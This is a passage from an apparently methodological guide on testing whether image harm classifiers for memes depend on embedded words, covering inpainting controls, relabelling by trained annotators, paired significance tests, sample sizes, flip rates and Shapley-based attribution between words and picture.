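| LaMa | 72.9 | −69.6 |
| SDXL (diffusion) | 71.2 | −67.8 |
| Blur | 68.4 | −64.2 |
| Random boxes | 12.3 | −0.1 |

The three fills gave similar results although they leave very different traces, and erasing random boxes gave a result close to zero. This is good evidence that the directions Steinberg and Gal found relate to text rather than to editing in general. But the last column measures the effect of intervening inside the model on images that still had their text, not the fall in score on edited copies, so the −0.1 does not show that random erasures leave a classifier's score unchanged. Steinberg and Gal also warn that the method is less reliable on dense documents, where inpainting models struggle to preserve the layout. Screenshots of long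 posts are likely to cause the same problem.

After a diffusion fill, it is important to copy only the masked areas back into the original image, even if the rest looks unchanged. Many diffusion models compress and rebuild the whole image, which slightly alters the areas outside the mask too. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, tested how much detectors of AI-edited images depend on these alterations. When they restored the original pixels outside the mask and kept the generated content, the accuracy of two commercial detectors fell from over 90% to about 55%, close to guessing. There is no reason to expect a harm classifier to be as sensitive to such traces as a detector built to find edits, but copying back only the masked areas takes little effort.

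How often a diffusion fill contains new words depends partly on the random seed, which sets the starting noise. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports that some seeds tended to produce unwanted text, based on an experiment that used OCR to measure how much text a diffusion model added to the filled areas of 500 image-mask pairs. A tester can change the seed when this happens. The OCR check should also cover the matched-patch copies, since a patch that gains a word no longer controls for picture damage alone.

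### How detectable the removal is

A neural network can detect a fill that looks perfect to a person. Yoshimatsu, Takezaki and Uchida (2025), in *Inverse Scene Text Removal*, trained a ResNet to classify whether a model had removed text from an image or the image had no text for some other reason. They tested two removal models, ViTEraser and DeepEraser, on the photographs in SCUT-EnsText.

The comparison images were difficult to choose because the network might learn a cue unrelated to text removal. The first set consisted of the dataset's own Photoshop-cleaned targets. The network might have learned to recognise Photoshop edits, so the second set used images that had never contained text. Neither set had passed through a removal model, which might leave detectable traces on every image it processes. For the third set, the researchers therefore ran the Photoshop-cleaned images through the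 same removal model, which had no text left to remove.

| Removal model | Against Photoshop-cleaned images (%) | Against images that never had text (%) | Against Photoshop-cleaned images run through the same model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViTEraser | 98.89 | 99.93 | 93.05 |
| DeepEraser | 97.97 | 95.91 | 97.29 |

The figures are accuracies on test images, and guessing would give about 50%. No single set excludes every unwanted cue. The images that never had text came from a different dataset, for instance, and those in the third set may still carry traces of Photoshop. But a cue available in one set is missing from another, and accuracy is above 93% in all of them. The lowest figure is plausibly due to ViTEraser sometimes erasing shapes that are not text. In one example it removed a circular graphic, perhaps because the graphic resembled the letter O, which left a comparison image with the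 same traces as an image that had lost its text.

The traces also show where the text was. A second network located the erased regions with an overlap of about 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. But when Yoshimatsu and colleagues trained a text recogniser on the erased regions, it got only about 2% of the test words exactly right.

The results show that removing text leaves traces a network can learn to detect, but these networks were trained to find them, and a harm classifier might not respond to them. Harmful and benign images still need the same edits. If a researcher trains a classifier on text-free copies of harmful images and untouched benign images, the classifier can get the labels right by detecting the editing. A test set made in the same way could also give misleading accuracy figures, because any response to the traces would affect only the harmful images.

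### Putting other text in the same place

To separate the effect of a caption's meaning from the effect of its presence, the tester can add a harmless sentence, such as "The library opens at nine on weekdays", to the text-free copy in the same position, font, size and colour as the original words.

To continue the example, suppose recall is 65% on the text-free copies and 72% when they carry a neutral caption. Of the 21 points lost when the text was removed, about 7 would then be due to the absence of any caption, and about 14 to the loss of what the original one said. Several different neutral captions are better than one, because a classifier may associate a particular sentence with benign images. Writing the original words back onto the text-free copy is another useful check. If recall does not return to nearly its former level, either the new lettering is a poor imitation or the fill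 has done damage that the words can't make up for.

Nonsense words avoid the problem that every real sentence means something. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses them in a version of the Stroop test, in which the task is to name the colour of the ink and ignore the word. It includes the made-up word "zarp" to test whether CLIP was responding to any text at all. Some made-up words, however, are too close to real ones. The study also uses "GRIV", and if a model answers "green" when that word is in red ink, this counts as a response to the text. For the same reason, a nonsense word that resembles a slur would be a bad choice for a harm test.

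Scrambled lettering goes further and removes the letters themselves. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, placed words on text-free photographs and made a control for every image. The control has the same background, position and colour, but a textured patch replaces the letters inside the same box. To make the patch, the software applies a Fourier transform to the letter shapes, shifts the waves by random amounts without changing their strength, and turns them back into pixels. The patch has the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the word but is illegible. The researchers repeated this on 96 backgrounds with six fonts and four vertical positions, so the results did not depend on one design.

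A scrambled patch no longer looks like writing, so a classifier that responds to captions in general may not treat it as a caption. Neutral words are therefore the better way to test whether the classifier responds to the meme layout. Scrambled patches can test whether it responds to any high-contrast band in that position.

### Images that never had text

A classifier can also do badly on text-free copies because it has rarely processed pictures without captions. When Kirk and colleagues sorted memes by type, about 96% of the Hateful Memes images were traditional captioned memes, compared with 77% of those from Pinterest. One classifier trained on Hateful Memes combined separate image and text scores. With OCR transcripts, its F1 score was 0.471 on Hateful Memes but 0.377 on the Pinterest memes, even though nobody had edited the pictures. The rough Pinterest labels and other differences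 between the collections may explain part of the gap, but a change in the kind of image can lower a score by itself.

The control is a set of harmful and benign images that never contained text, judged under the same policy. If recall on them is close to 90%, unfamiliarity with text-free images is unlikely to explain the 65% recall on the text-free copies. Low recall is harder to interpret, because the classifier may be unused to images without captions or may depend on words in general. The tester can also use the control images to check the fill, by erasing caption-shaped regions from them. Any change in the output must come from the editing, because the images had no words to remove.

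Such a set needs both harmful and benign images, or the presence of text will predict the label. Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Feels Bad Man* when they investigated how much text matters in hateful memes. One of their training sets combined 2,778 hateful images without text from the anonymous forum 4chan with 5,481 harmless memes with text from Hateful Memes. A classifier could label every image in it correctly by checking for text or by recognising which collection the image came from. High accuracy on new images from the same mixture would therefore not show that the classifier had learned anything about hate.

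Jennifer and colleagues instead tested the classifier on memes from Hateful Memes, all of which contain text. It caught 69% of the hateful ones, with an AUROC of 81. A version trained on 4chan memes with text caught 80%, with an AUROC of 85. They concluded from these similar scores that a meme's visual content can convey hate without text.

The scores can't support that conclusion. The test included no hateful images without text, so the 69% doesn't show how many of those the classifier would catch. The test memes also had their captions, so the classifier may not have reached its correct answers from the pictures alone. The AUROC does show that the classifier had learned to do more than check for text, since that check would give the same answer for every meme in the test. It may still have learned to treat text as a sign that an image is harmless. That would fit the lower recall, but the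 differences in size and content between the two training sets might also explain it.

A training set without this flaw would contain hateful and harmless images from both 4chan and Facebook, some with text and some without. Within each source, text would be equally common in hateful and harmless images.

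## When reading the words is the task and when it is a shortcut

With good controls, a tester can show that removing the words from an image changed a classifier's output. That change may be correct, because removing the words can also change the correct label. For example, a landscape with a slur printed across it is a harmful image, and a good classifier should stop flagging it once the slur is removed.

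Erasing words can also turn a permitted image into a forbidden one. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy lets users report on, neutrally discuss or condemn extremist groups if they make their intent clear. Meta removes content by default when the intent is unclear, as it can be when a reference has no caption. Meta would allow a photograph of a swastika banner with "Never again" written across it, but might remove a copy with the words erased.

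Automated moderation can also miss the words in an image by accident. In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture to Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It had a title and descriptions in Portuguese and eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Facebook's nudity rules made an exception for breast cancer awareness, but its automated system removed the post anyway. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the system had failed to recognise "Breast Cancer" on the image, the words that distinguished it from ordinary nudity.

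### Relabelling the text-free copies

Relabelling means judging again whether an image is harmful after its words are removed. The tester then compares the classifier's output on each text-free copy with the new label.

Someone has to check the edited copies, because the source of the harm in the original image does not reliably predict the new label. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models*, GPT-4o classified 490 hateful memes from a Hateful Memes test set by the source of the hate, and attributed it to the text alone in 280 of them. The rewriting system gave those 280 memes new text that was meant to be harmless. Human experts judged 262 of the new versions non-hateful and 18 still hateful. In those 18, the hate may have come from the picture or from the new text. This system replaced the words rather than erasing them, but a tester who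 assumed that all 280 memes had become benign would have mislabeled about 6% of them.

The same study gives a reason not to leave this judgement to a model. GPT-4o classed 141 of the 490 memes, or 29%, as hateful only because of the combination of image and text. Kiela and colleagues put that share at about 80%. The definitions may differ a little, but not enough to explain a gap that large.

A panel of models doesn't fully solve the problem. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* has several language models label each meme, and people review only the memes that get inconsistent answers. This saves a lot of work, but models trained on similar data may share a shortcut and agree on a wrong label, which nobody will then check. The review screen also shows the models' answers as checkboxes, which could sway the reviewer.

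People trained in the policy should therefore do the relabelling. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful version of this labelling for 8,187 pairs of an image and a separate text query. Each pair has one label for the image alone, one for the text alone and one for the two together. The 225 annotators all had more than two years of similar experience, and they practised on 170 examples while the researchers refined the guidelines. Three people judged the text and the combination in most pairs, but a single author judged the images. For a text-removal test, the image-only label matters most, so several people should assign it independently.

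The raters shouldn't know what the classifier answered, and nobody should judge an edited copy after seeing its original. A rater who remembers a slur from the original may see something sinister in the landscape behind it. Mixing in pictures that never had text also helps keep raters from taking a visible fill as a sign that harmful text was removed.

### Which policy, and what to do about disagreement

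The raters should label both the originals and the copies under the policy the tester is using to judge the classifier. A dataset's existing labels may come from a different policy. If the tester keeps those labels for the originals, some labels will change between original and copy because the policies differ rather than because the words are missing.

Even two versions of one company's policy can lead to different labels. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy once listed comparisons of women to household objects among its forbidden attacks, but the current list does not include them. The tester should therefore save the exact policy text that the raters used. This isn't always done. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half rested on a contested definition or had none.

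Annotators will still disagree about some combinations. Palaskar and colleagues report how often two annotators chose the same label for an image-text combination from safe, borderline, unsafe and "not sure". Agreement was 94% when the image, the text and the combination were all safe. When the combination was unsafe, agreement was 65% if only the text was unsafe on its own and 63% if only the image was. Some of these disagreements may have been about whether a combination was unsafe or only borderline.

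Experts with plenty of time also disagree. One post in the Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) showed a woman with the words "Slavic Army" and a Kolovrat, a type of swastika, superimposed on her face covering. A majority of the Board found that the post glorified white nationalism, but a minority found no violation under the same policy because Slavic pride also has cultural and historical meanings.

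Asking raters more specific questions can help. *Beyond Hate* (2026), which relabels Hateful Memes separately for uncivil tone and intolerant content, cites evidence that annotators agree most when they judge tone and content at the same time. Raters viewing a text-free copy could say whether they recognise an extremist symbol and, separately, whether the picture endorses it. If they agree on the symbol but not on the endorsement, the policy probably needs a clearer rule.

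When raters disagree, the usual remedy is a majority vote, with an extra expert to break ties, as in the meme-rewriting study. The resulting label doesn't show how much the raters disagreed. It is better to keep the individual votes, report the main result on images with unanimous labels, and then report it again with the contested images included. Suppose raters agree that 180 copies are harmful and split on another 20, and the classifier flags 150 of the first group and 5 of the second. Its recall is 83% on the unanimous cases and 78% if all the contested ones count as harmful. If including the contested images reversed the conclusion, the test would be inconclusive.

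### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images with words in them, 500 are benign and stay benign without the words, 200 are harmful because of the picture alone, 200 because of the words alone, and 100 only because of the combination. Erasing the words makes the last two groups benign, which leaves 200 harmful images and 800 benign ones.

Two hypothetical classifiers could both score 100% on the original images. One applies the policy perfectly. The other flags any image that contains a word from a list, and each of the 500 harmful images happens to contain at least one of those words, while none of the benign images do. For images whose picture makes them harmful, the word could be the name of the forum they came from.

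| Group | Images | Correct label without words | Perfect classifier | Word matcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 500 | Benign | Benign | Benign |
| Harmful by picture | 200 | Harmful | Harmful | Benign |
| Harmful by words | 200 | Benign | Benign | Benign |
| Harmful by combination | 100 | Benign | Benign | Benign |
| Accuracy on old labels | 1,000 | – | 70% | 50% |
| Accuracy on new labels | 1,000 | – | 100% | 80% |

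Scored against the old labels, the perfect classifier appears to lose 30 points when the words are removed. All 300 of its apparent errors are correct answers that don't match the old labels. Anyone who skipped relabelling would correctly conclude that the classifier relied heavily on text, but would wrongly consider this a fault.

The new labels fix that problem but make the word matcher look better than it is. It flags none of the copies, so it scores 80% only because 80% of them are benign, and it misses all 200 images that are harmful because of their visual content.

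Those 200 images are the only ones on which a perfect classifier and a word matcher give different answers. The main result of a text-removal test should therefore be recall on images that are harmful because of the picture, measured before and after removing the words, with matched-patch copies to account for damage from the editing. Overall accuracy mixes these images with hundreds of others on which both classifiers give the same answer.

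Benign images that contain words from the list would also be informative, because the word matcher would flag the originals and clear their text-free copies, although both are benign. Images that become harmful when the words are removed, such as the "Never again" banner, need a separate group because the correct output changes in the opposite direction.

Many meme datasets contain few memes whose picture is harmful without the words. When Kiela and colleagues built Hateful Memes, their annotators first discarded source memes with nudity, self-injury or calls to violence, among other things. GPT-4o attributed the hate to the picture alone in only 38 of the 490 hateful memes, and to the picture and the text independently in another 31. Its sorting is doubtful, but even all 69 images together would be a small sample. A tester will usually have to find harmful pictures elsewhere.

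### What the classifier is supposed to detect

Whether a classifier should use words depends on what it is used for. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that validity in educational testing is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of a score. Validity is therefore not a property of the test itself. For example, 90% accuracy on captioned memes might be good evidence that a classifier will catch similar memes next month but poor evidence that it recognises violent pictures.

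The same paper describes two threats to validity identified by Samuel Messick, and both apply here. Construct under-representation means that a test leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure, as a harm benchmark does if every harmful image has a caption. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something the test is not supposed to measure. In one form, which Messick called "construct-irrelevant easiness", an irrelevant feature makes questions easier for people who lack the skill being tested. The forum name in the example is such a feature for the word matcher.

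Developers differ in what they design their classifiers to assess. Microsoft offers a moderation service that analyses the picture, any text in it and any text attached to it, so the service is at fault if it ignores a caption. OpenAI lists hate and harassment as "text only" categories for its moderation model, and an image sent without accompanying text scores 0 in both, whatever it shows. A tester who removed the words from such an image and saw no change in its hate score might mistake this for robustness, when the model doesn't score images for hate. The test makes sense for violence, self-harm and most sexual content, because the model does accept images for those categories.

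### Legitimate reading and shortcuts

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of feature that are often called spurious. Some, like the punctuation in a film review, are irrelevant to the label, and a model should ignore them. Others, like the word "not", have an effect that depends on context. "Not" doesn't make a review negative by itself, but even an ideal model must use it to label the review correctly. The forum name is like punctuation, while a slur is more like "not", because its effect depends on whether it is used to insult people or quoted to condemn the insult.

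Counting how often a word occurs in harmful images can't show whether reading it is the task or a shortcut. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) used a small artificial grammar to show that a feature can correlate with a label even when changing the feature wouldn't change the label. A feature can also be uncorrelated with a label even when changing it would change the label. He concludes that identifying the correlations that threaten a model requires knowledge of the subject. In a text-removal test, the relabelling provides that knowledge by showing whether the words mattered to the correct label.

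For a yes-or-no classifier, there are four possible outcomes when the words go:

| | Output stays the same | Output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label stays the same | No sign of reliance on words | Shortcut, unless damage to the picture explains it |
| Correct label changes | Wrong on one of the two versions | Consistent with legitimate reading |

The last cell is worded only as "consistent with" because a crude word matcher and a classifier that understood the slur would both label the landscape harmless once the slur was removed. To tell them apart, the tester needs images in which the same word is harmless, such as a classroom poster listing insults that pupils must not use.

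Scores between 0 and 1 take a little more care to interpret than yes-or-no answers. If a picture of a beating has a caption that praises the violence, both the picture and the caption are harmful, so the classifier may reasonably give the text-free copy a lower score, as long as it still flags that copy.

Once deployed, a classifier that uses words as a shortcut misses harmful images that lack the usual words and flags benign images that contain them. A benchmark in which the words and the harm always occur together can't reveal either error.

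### Should a visual classifier use words at all?

On one view, any use of words is a weakness in a visual classifier, because anyone can add, misspell or crop a caption in seconds and platforms already have separate tools for text. *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* presents its method as more robust because it depends less on text. Eisenstein discusses a stronger position from earlier work on language, that every correlation between a label and a single input feature is spurious.

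The robustness argument is sound when the words are missing only from the classifier's input. If OCR fails on a meme, users can still read the caption, so the correct label hasn't changed, and a classifier that still gets it right without the transcript is better. The argument doesn't apply when the words are removed from the image itself. If only an empty landscape remains, a classifier that still flagged it would be wrong, even though it would depend less on text.

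Ignoring words also makes some decisions impossible. If one tool judges only pictures and another judges only text, neither will flag the bleach bottle captioned "Thirsty? Help yourself." Ignoring words can also lead to the removal of acceptable images, as with the breast cancer post. Meta reports in *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* that it improved its detection of the text in such posts in 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, this helped send human reviewers an additional 2,500 items that its systems would previously have removed. Meta doesn't say how many of those the reviewers kept, but the words were evidently useful. The first view therefore suits a classifier whose policy covers only what a picture depicts, with no exceptions that depend on text.

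The opposing view is that words are part of an image's meaning, so a classifier should use them as a person would. Platform rules mostly fit this view. Meta's hateful conduct policy covers attacks "in written or visual form", and Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) warns that banning such symbols outright could limit discussion of history, linguistics and art. The Oversight Board decided its symbols cases by weighing the signals together. In one case, it found that the combination of an iron cross with a swastika, the slogan "Defend Europe" and the symbols in the caption glorified white supremacy, although each might have been acceptable alone.

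This second view better describes what most platforms want, but it doesn't justify missing pictures that are harmful without their captions. Nor does it justify flagging every image that contains a particular word, since a person would distinguish an insult from a poster condemning it. A developer who defends a classifier on these grounds should be able to show that it still flags harmful pictures after their captions are removed, and that it gives different answers when the same word appears in an attack and in a condemnation.

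## Measuring the change and dividing credit between words and picture

The tester should compare the classifier's output for each original image with its output for the text-free copy. Some images are harder to classify than others, and comparing them in pairs keeps much of that variation out of the result.

### What to count

Accuracy can hide a large change that recall and the false-positive rate (the share of benign images flagged) reveal. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of harmful and benign images, and their correct labels don't depend on their words. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful originals and wrongly flags 30% of the benign ones has an accuracy of 80%. If it catches 65% and wrongly flags 5% on the text-free copies, its accuracy is still 80%, even though it flags far fewer images of both kinds.

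Raw scores contain information that the labels leave out. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop from 0.98 to 0.55 leaves an image flagged, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 clears it. The first drop is much stronger evidence that the words mattered. The average change in score therefore belongs in the results alongside the two rates.

A vision-language model that samples its answers at random may also label the same image differently from one run to the next. Running the model twice on the original images shows how often this happens.

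### Testing whether the change could be chance

McNemar's test is the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no answers. Suppose a tester has 400 images that are harmful by picture, so the classifier should flag every original and every text-free copy. These are the results:

| | Text-free copy flagged | Text-free copy not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flagged | 250 | 110 | 360 |
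| Original not flagged | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 260 | 140 | 400 |

Recall falls from 90% (360 of 400) to 65% (260 of 400). The test uses only the 120 images on which the answer changed. If removing the words had no overall effect on flagging, about half of those images should have lost their flag and half should have gained one. In fact 110 lost it and 10 gained it. With b for the first number and c for the second:

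χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (110 − 10)² / (110 + 10) ≈ 83.3

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so it can't plausibly explain 83.3. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which compares code-writing prompts on the same set of problems, uses this formula with the ratio b/c. Here the ratio is 11, so 11 images lost their flag for each one that gained it.

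Some versions of the test subtract 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it, a continuity correction that makes the test less likely to find a significant difference. The correction hardly matters here, since the statistic only drops to 81.7, but it can matter when few answers change. If 9 images lose their flag and 2 gain one, the uncorrected test gives a p-value of 0.035, which is significant at the usual 5% level. An exact test, which treats each change as a coin toss, gives 0.065, which is not significant. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact test when fewer than 25 answers change and the corrected one otherwise. This rule is reasonable, although it slightly reduces sensitivity. In simulations with 500 pairs in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), the exact and corrected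 tests detected a real difference about 76% of the time, compared with 79% for the uncorrected test.

To test the net effect of the words, the tester makes the same table with matched-patch copies in place of the originals.

### How many images the test needs

Even a tiny change becomes significant with enough images, so a significant result doesn't show how large the change is. In the example, the fall is 25 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 30. A tester who treated the originals and copies as two unrelated sets would need about a third more images for an equally narrow interval. The difference is often larger. In 40 comparisons of language models, Kotawala found that a formula for unrelated sets required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula.

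For yes-or-no answers, the paired formula can take this form:

N = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

N is the number of images needed, δ is the fall in recall the tester wants to detect, and d is the share of images on which the answer changes. Both δ and d are written as fractions. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall at the 5% significance level. If 15% of answers change, detecting a fall of 5 points takes about 460 images.

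Existing meme datasets contain few harmful pictures, so tests that use them can miss small falls. GPT-4o found 69 such pictures in a Hateful Memes test set. If answers changed on 30% of them, the test could reliably detect only falls of about 18 points or more.

These formulas assume that the images are independent, but many memes share a template. If a classifier relies on the caption for one version of a template, it may well do so for the others, in which case ten versions provide much less evidence than ten unrelated memes. Kotawala found the same problem in a comparison of two language models on an exam with 14 subjects. The gap between the models was concentrated in certain subjects, and accounting for this raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621.

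A bootstrap can account for images that share a template. The software draws whole templates at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, then recalculates the fall in recall. It repeats both steps a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. The same procedure works for the average change in raw score, which McNemar's test can't assess.

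Copies of one image made with different fills or patch positions are not independent. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had a similar problem because it applied several strategies to the same items, so it used a mixed-effects logistic regression. This model estimates the effect of each version while allowing some items to be harder than others.

### Flip rate and correct flip rate

In the McNemar example, "harmful" was the correct label with and without the words, so every lost flag was an error. When an image is harmful because of its words, or because of the combination of words and picture, the text-free copy is usually relabelled benign, and the classifier's answer should change. Among pairs whose correct labels differ, the flip rate is the share on which the prediction changes, and the correct flip rate is the share on which both predictions are right.

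Suppose 200 harmful images each have a benign copy with the text removed. The classifier flags the original and clears the copy in 120 pairs, does the reverse in 20, flags both versions in 40, and clears both in 20. Its flip rate is 140/200, or 70%, and its correct flip rate is 120/200, or 60%. The 10-point gap comes from the 20 pairs in which it clears the harmful original and flags the benign copy.

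Random guessing alone would give a flip rate of 50% and a correct flip rate of 25%. A classifier that flags every image scores 0% on both measures, even though half of its answers are right.

*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses both measures on two kinds of pairs. In 457 pairs from the paper's own benchmark, MuPHI, the picture stays the same and a new caption makes the meme harmless. In 1,050 pairs from Hateful Memes, only the picture changes. Using both is a good precaution, because a classifier that responded only to captions could do well on the first set but would never change its answer on the second.

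*VisualFLIP* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, measures pair accuracy. A model must answer the same question correctly about an image and about an edited version with a different correct answer, so pair accuracy amounts to a correct flip rate. In one experiment, the model sees the edited image after the original in the same conversation. A text-removal test should start a new conversation for each copy, because otherwise the model still has access to the erased words.

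### Two training experiments that answer different questions

Papers on meme classifiers report results on images without words from two different experiments.

Researchers can run two kinds of experiment with text-free images. In the first, they train a classifier on original images and test it on text-free copies, which measures how much that classifier relies on the words. In the second, they train and test a new classifier on text-free copies, which measures how well a classifier of that design can do when it has only pictures to learn from.

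Suppose a classifier has an AUROC of 85 on original images and 60 on text-free copies. If a new classifier trained on text-free copies reaches 80, the pictures contained plenty of useful evidence that the first classifier did not learn to use. If the new one reaches only 62, the pictures probably contained little evidence. A researcher who ran only the retraining experiment and got 80 might wrongly conclude that the original classifier could manage without the text.

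The two results can differ greatly. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained an image-recognition network, ResNet-50, to 76.68% accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection. When they replaced a random 90% of each test image's pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information needed, and the first network failed mainly because it had never trained on such images. Filling in a caption is a much milder edit, but the first experiment still needs matched-patch copies.

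Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar images, but the result no longer describes the original classifier. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The new classifier may learn to use a uniform or a gesture that the original never used, and an operator who has deployed the original needs to know what that classifier relies on.

The second experiment also needs controls. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, trained networks to recognise bird species from photographs with 30% of each image erased at random. Accuracy was 72.7% when the erased pixels were scattered and 43.8% when they formed a single rectangle. Captions are also solid blocks, so a classifier trained on text-free copies may do badly because of the parts of the picture that the captions covered. Training another classifier on matched-patch copies shows roughly how much the loss of picture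 area lowers accuracy.

Fills can also introduce a new shortcut. If harmful memes in the training set have longer captions than harmless ones, their copies have larger filled areas, and the new classifier can learn to associate large fills with harm. Adding random erasures until both groups have equally large filled areas would prevent this.

The choice of labels changes what the second experiment measures. If the text-free copies are relabeled, it measures how well a classifier can apply the policy to pictures. If they keep the old labels, it measures how well the pictures predict whether the original memes were harmful, including those that were harmful only because of their words. A high score on memes harmful only because of their words would suggest that certain pictures tend to accompany harmful captions in the dataset, which a classifier could use as a shortcut.

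### Four conditions instead of two

Erasing the words shows how the classifier's predictions change when only the picture is left, but not what it can predict from the words alone. This matters when the picture and the words support the same answer. Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026), in *Ill-Posed by Design*, point out that removing one of several sufficient cues may leave a prediction unchanged, so an unchanged prediction doesn't prove that the model didn't use the cue.

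Modality attribution means dividing a classifier's performance or score between the words and the picture. The simplest version uses four conditions. In this hypothetical example, the scores are average harm scores out of 100 for a set of harmful memes:

| Condition | Image given to the classifier | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The original | 85 |
| Picture only | The text-free copy | 60 |
| Words only | The same lettering on a plain background | 70 |
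| Neither | The plain background | 50 |

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is a way to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the words and the picture. Starting from "neither", the tester adds one and then the other, and notes how much each raises the score. The answer depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over both orders:

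- credit for words = ½ × [(words only − neither) + (both − picture only)] = ½ × [(70 − 50) + (85 − 60)] = 22.5
- credit for picture = ½ × [(picture only − neither) + (both − words only)] = ½ × [(60 − 50) + (85 − 70)] = 12.5

The two credits add up to 35 points, the difference between "both" and "neither". An ordinary text-removal test measures only the difference between "both" and "picture only", which is 25 points here.

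The interaction is the part of the score that depends on having the words and picture together:

interaction = both − picture only − words only + neither = 85 − 60 − 70 + 50 = 5

The words alone add 20 points and the picture alone adds 10, but together they add 35, so the interaction is 5 points. The Shapley values, 22.5 for the words and 12.5 for the picture, each already include half of the interaction, so adding the 5 points to them would count it twice.

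Papers handle the interaction differently, so their figures may not be directly comparable. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) report it separately, which would give 20 points for words, 10 for the picture and 5 for the interaction. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026), which studies predictions from tissue images and gene activity, defines the interaction with a factor of one half, so it would be 2.5.

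Reporting the interaction separately is better for harm classifiers, because Shapley values alone can be the same for two classifiers that behave in opposite ways:

| Image | Both | Picture only | Words only | Neither | Credit for words | Credit for picture | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only in combination | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Harmful either way | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 40 | 40 | −80 |

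The first row could be the bleach bottle captioned "Thirsty? Help yourself." The second could be a photograph of a beating with a caption that praises it. Erasing the words lowers the first image's score by 80 points and leaves the second's unchanged. In a set with equal numbers of each, the average interaction would be zero even though it was large for every image. The tester should therefore calculate the values for each image and report separate averages for harm from the picture, from the words and from their combination.

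Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2021), in *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes*, ran an early test of this kind on CLIP, using separate captions rather than text inside the images. They measured how strongly CLIP preferred a caption about the objects in a photograph to one that named the type of place. In some conditions, they removed the objects' names from the first caption, covered the objects in the photograph with grey, or did both. On one dataset, the preference was 95.7% with nothing removed, 67.2% without the names, 71.2% without the objects and 63.3% without either. The formulas above give 18.2 points to the names and 14.2 to the objects, with an interaction of 20.6. The names and objects together therefore raised the preference by much more than the sum of what each added alone.

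On the other dataset, the same calculation gives the objects a credit of about −33 points, because CLIP preferred the caption about objects less when the objects were visible. Words should also get negative credit for harm if they lower a classifier's harm score, as "Never again" might when written across a photograph of a swastika banner.

The interaction also depends on the scale of the scores. Many classifiers calculate log-odds and then convert them to a probability. Suppose the log-odds are 0 with neither picture nor words, 1 with the picture alone, 2 with the words alone and 3 with both. The effects add up, so the interaction is zero. But as probabilities, the scores are about 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, and the interaction is −16 percentage points. It appears only because a probability has little room to rise as it approaches 100%. Hasić and colleagues use log-odds, which is sensible when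 the classifier provides them.

### The arbitrary "neither" condition

The Shapley formula doesn't specify what an image with neither words nor picture should look like. It could be black, grey, a blur or a harmless photograph of something else, and the classifier will score any of these.

Suppose the "neither" score of 50 in the example came from a grey rectangle, and a photograph of a lawn scores 30. If the lawn replaces the rectangle and the other three scores stay the same, the credit for words rises from 22.5 to 32.5 and the credit for the picture rises from 12.5 to 22.5. The interaction changes from 5 to −15, so the words and picture now seem to overlap instead of reinforcing each other, even though the classifier and the memes are the same.

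The words still get 10 points more credit than the picture, because the difference between the two credits always equals the "words only" score minus the "picture only" score. But the "words only" image needs a background too, and the choice of background can change its score. If the lettering scores 70 on grey and 55 on the lawn, switching from grey to the lawn gives the picture 5 points more credit than the words.

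Researchers have chosen different baselines. *Towards Balanced Active Learning for Multimodal Classification* (2023) replaces a missing input's features with zeros. The glioma study replaces them with the dataset's average features, then checks the result by using zeros and other patients' features instead. That check is worth copying because a conclusion that holds with only one baseline is weak.

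Hasić and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution, avoids blank inputs by searching for a similar input that the classifier labels differently, using one diffusion model to edit the image and another to edit the text. The edited input serves as the "neither" condition, and mixing its image and text with the originals gives the other conditions. The credits therefore reflect what separates the original from a similar input with a different label, which is often more useful than comparing it with a grey rectangle. However, the credits depend on which edited input the search finds, and each search takes 45 to 71 seconds on one graphics processor.

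### Adding a transcript

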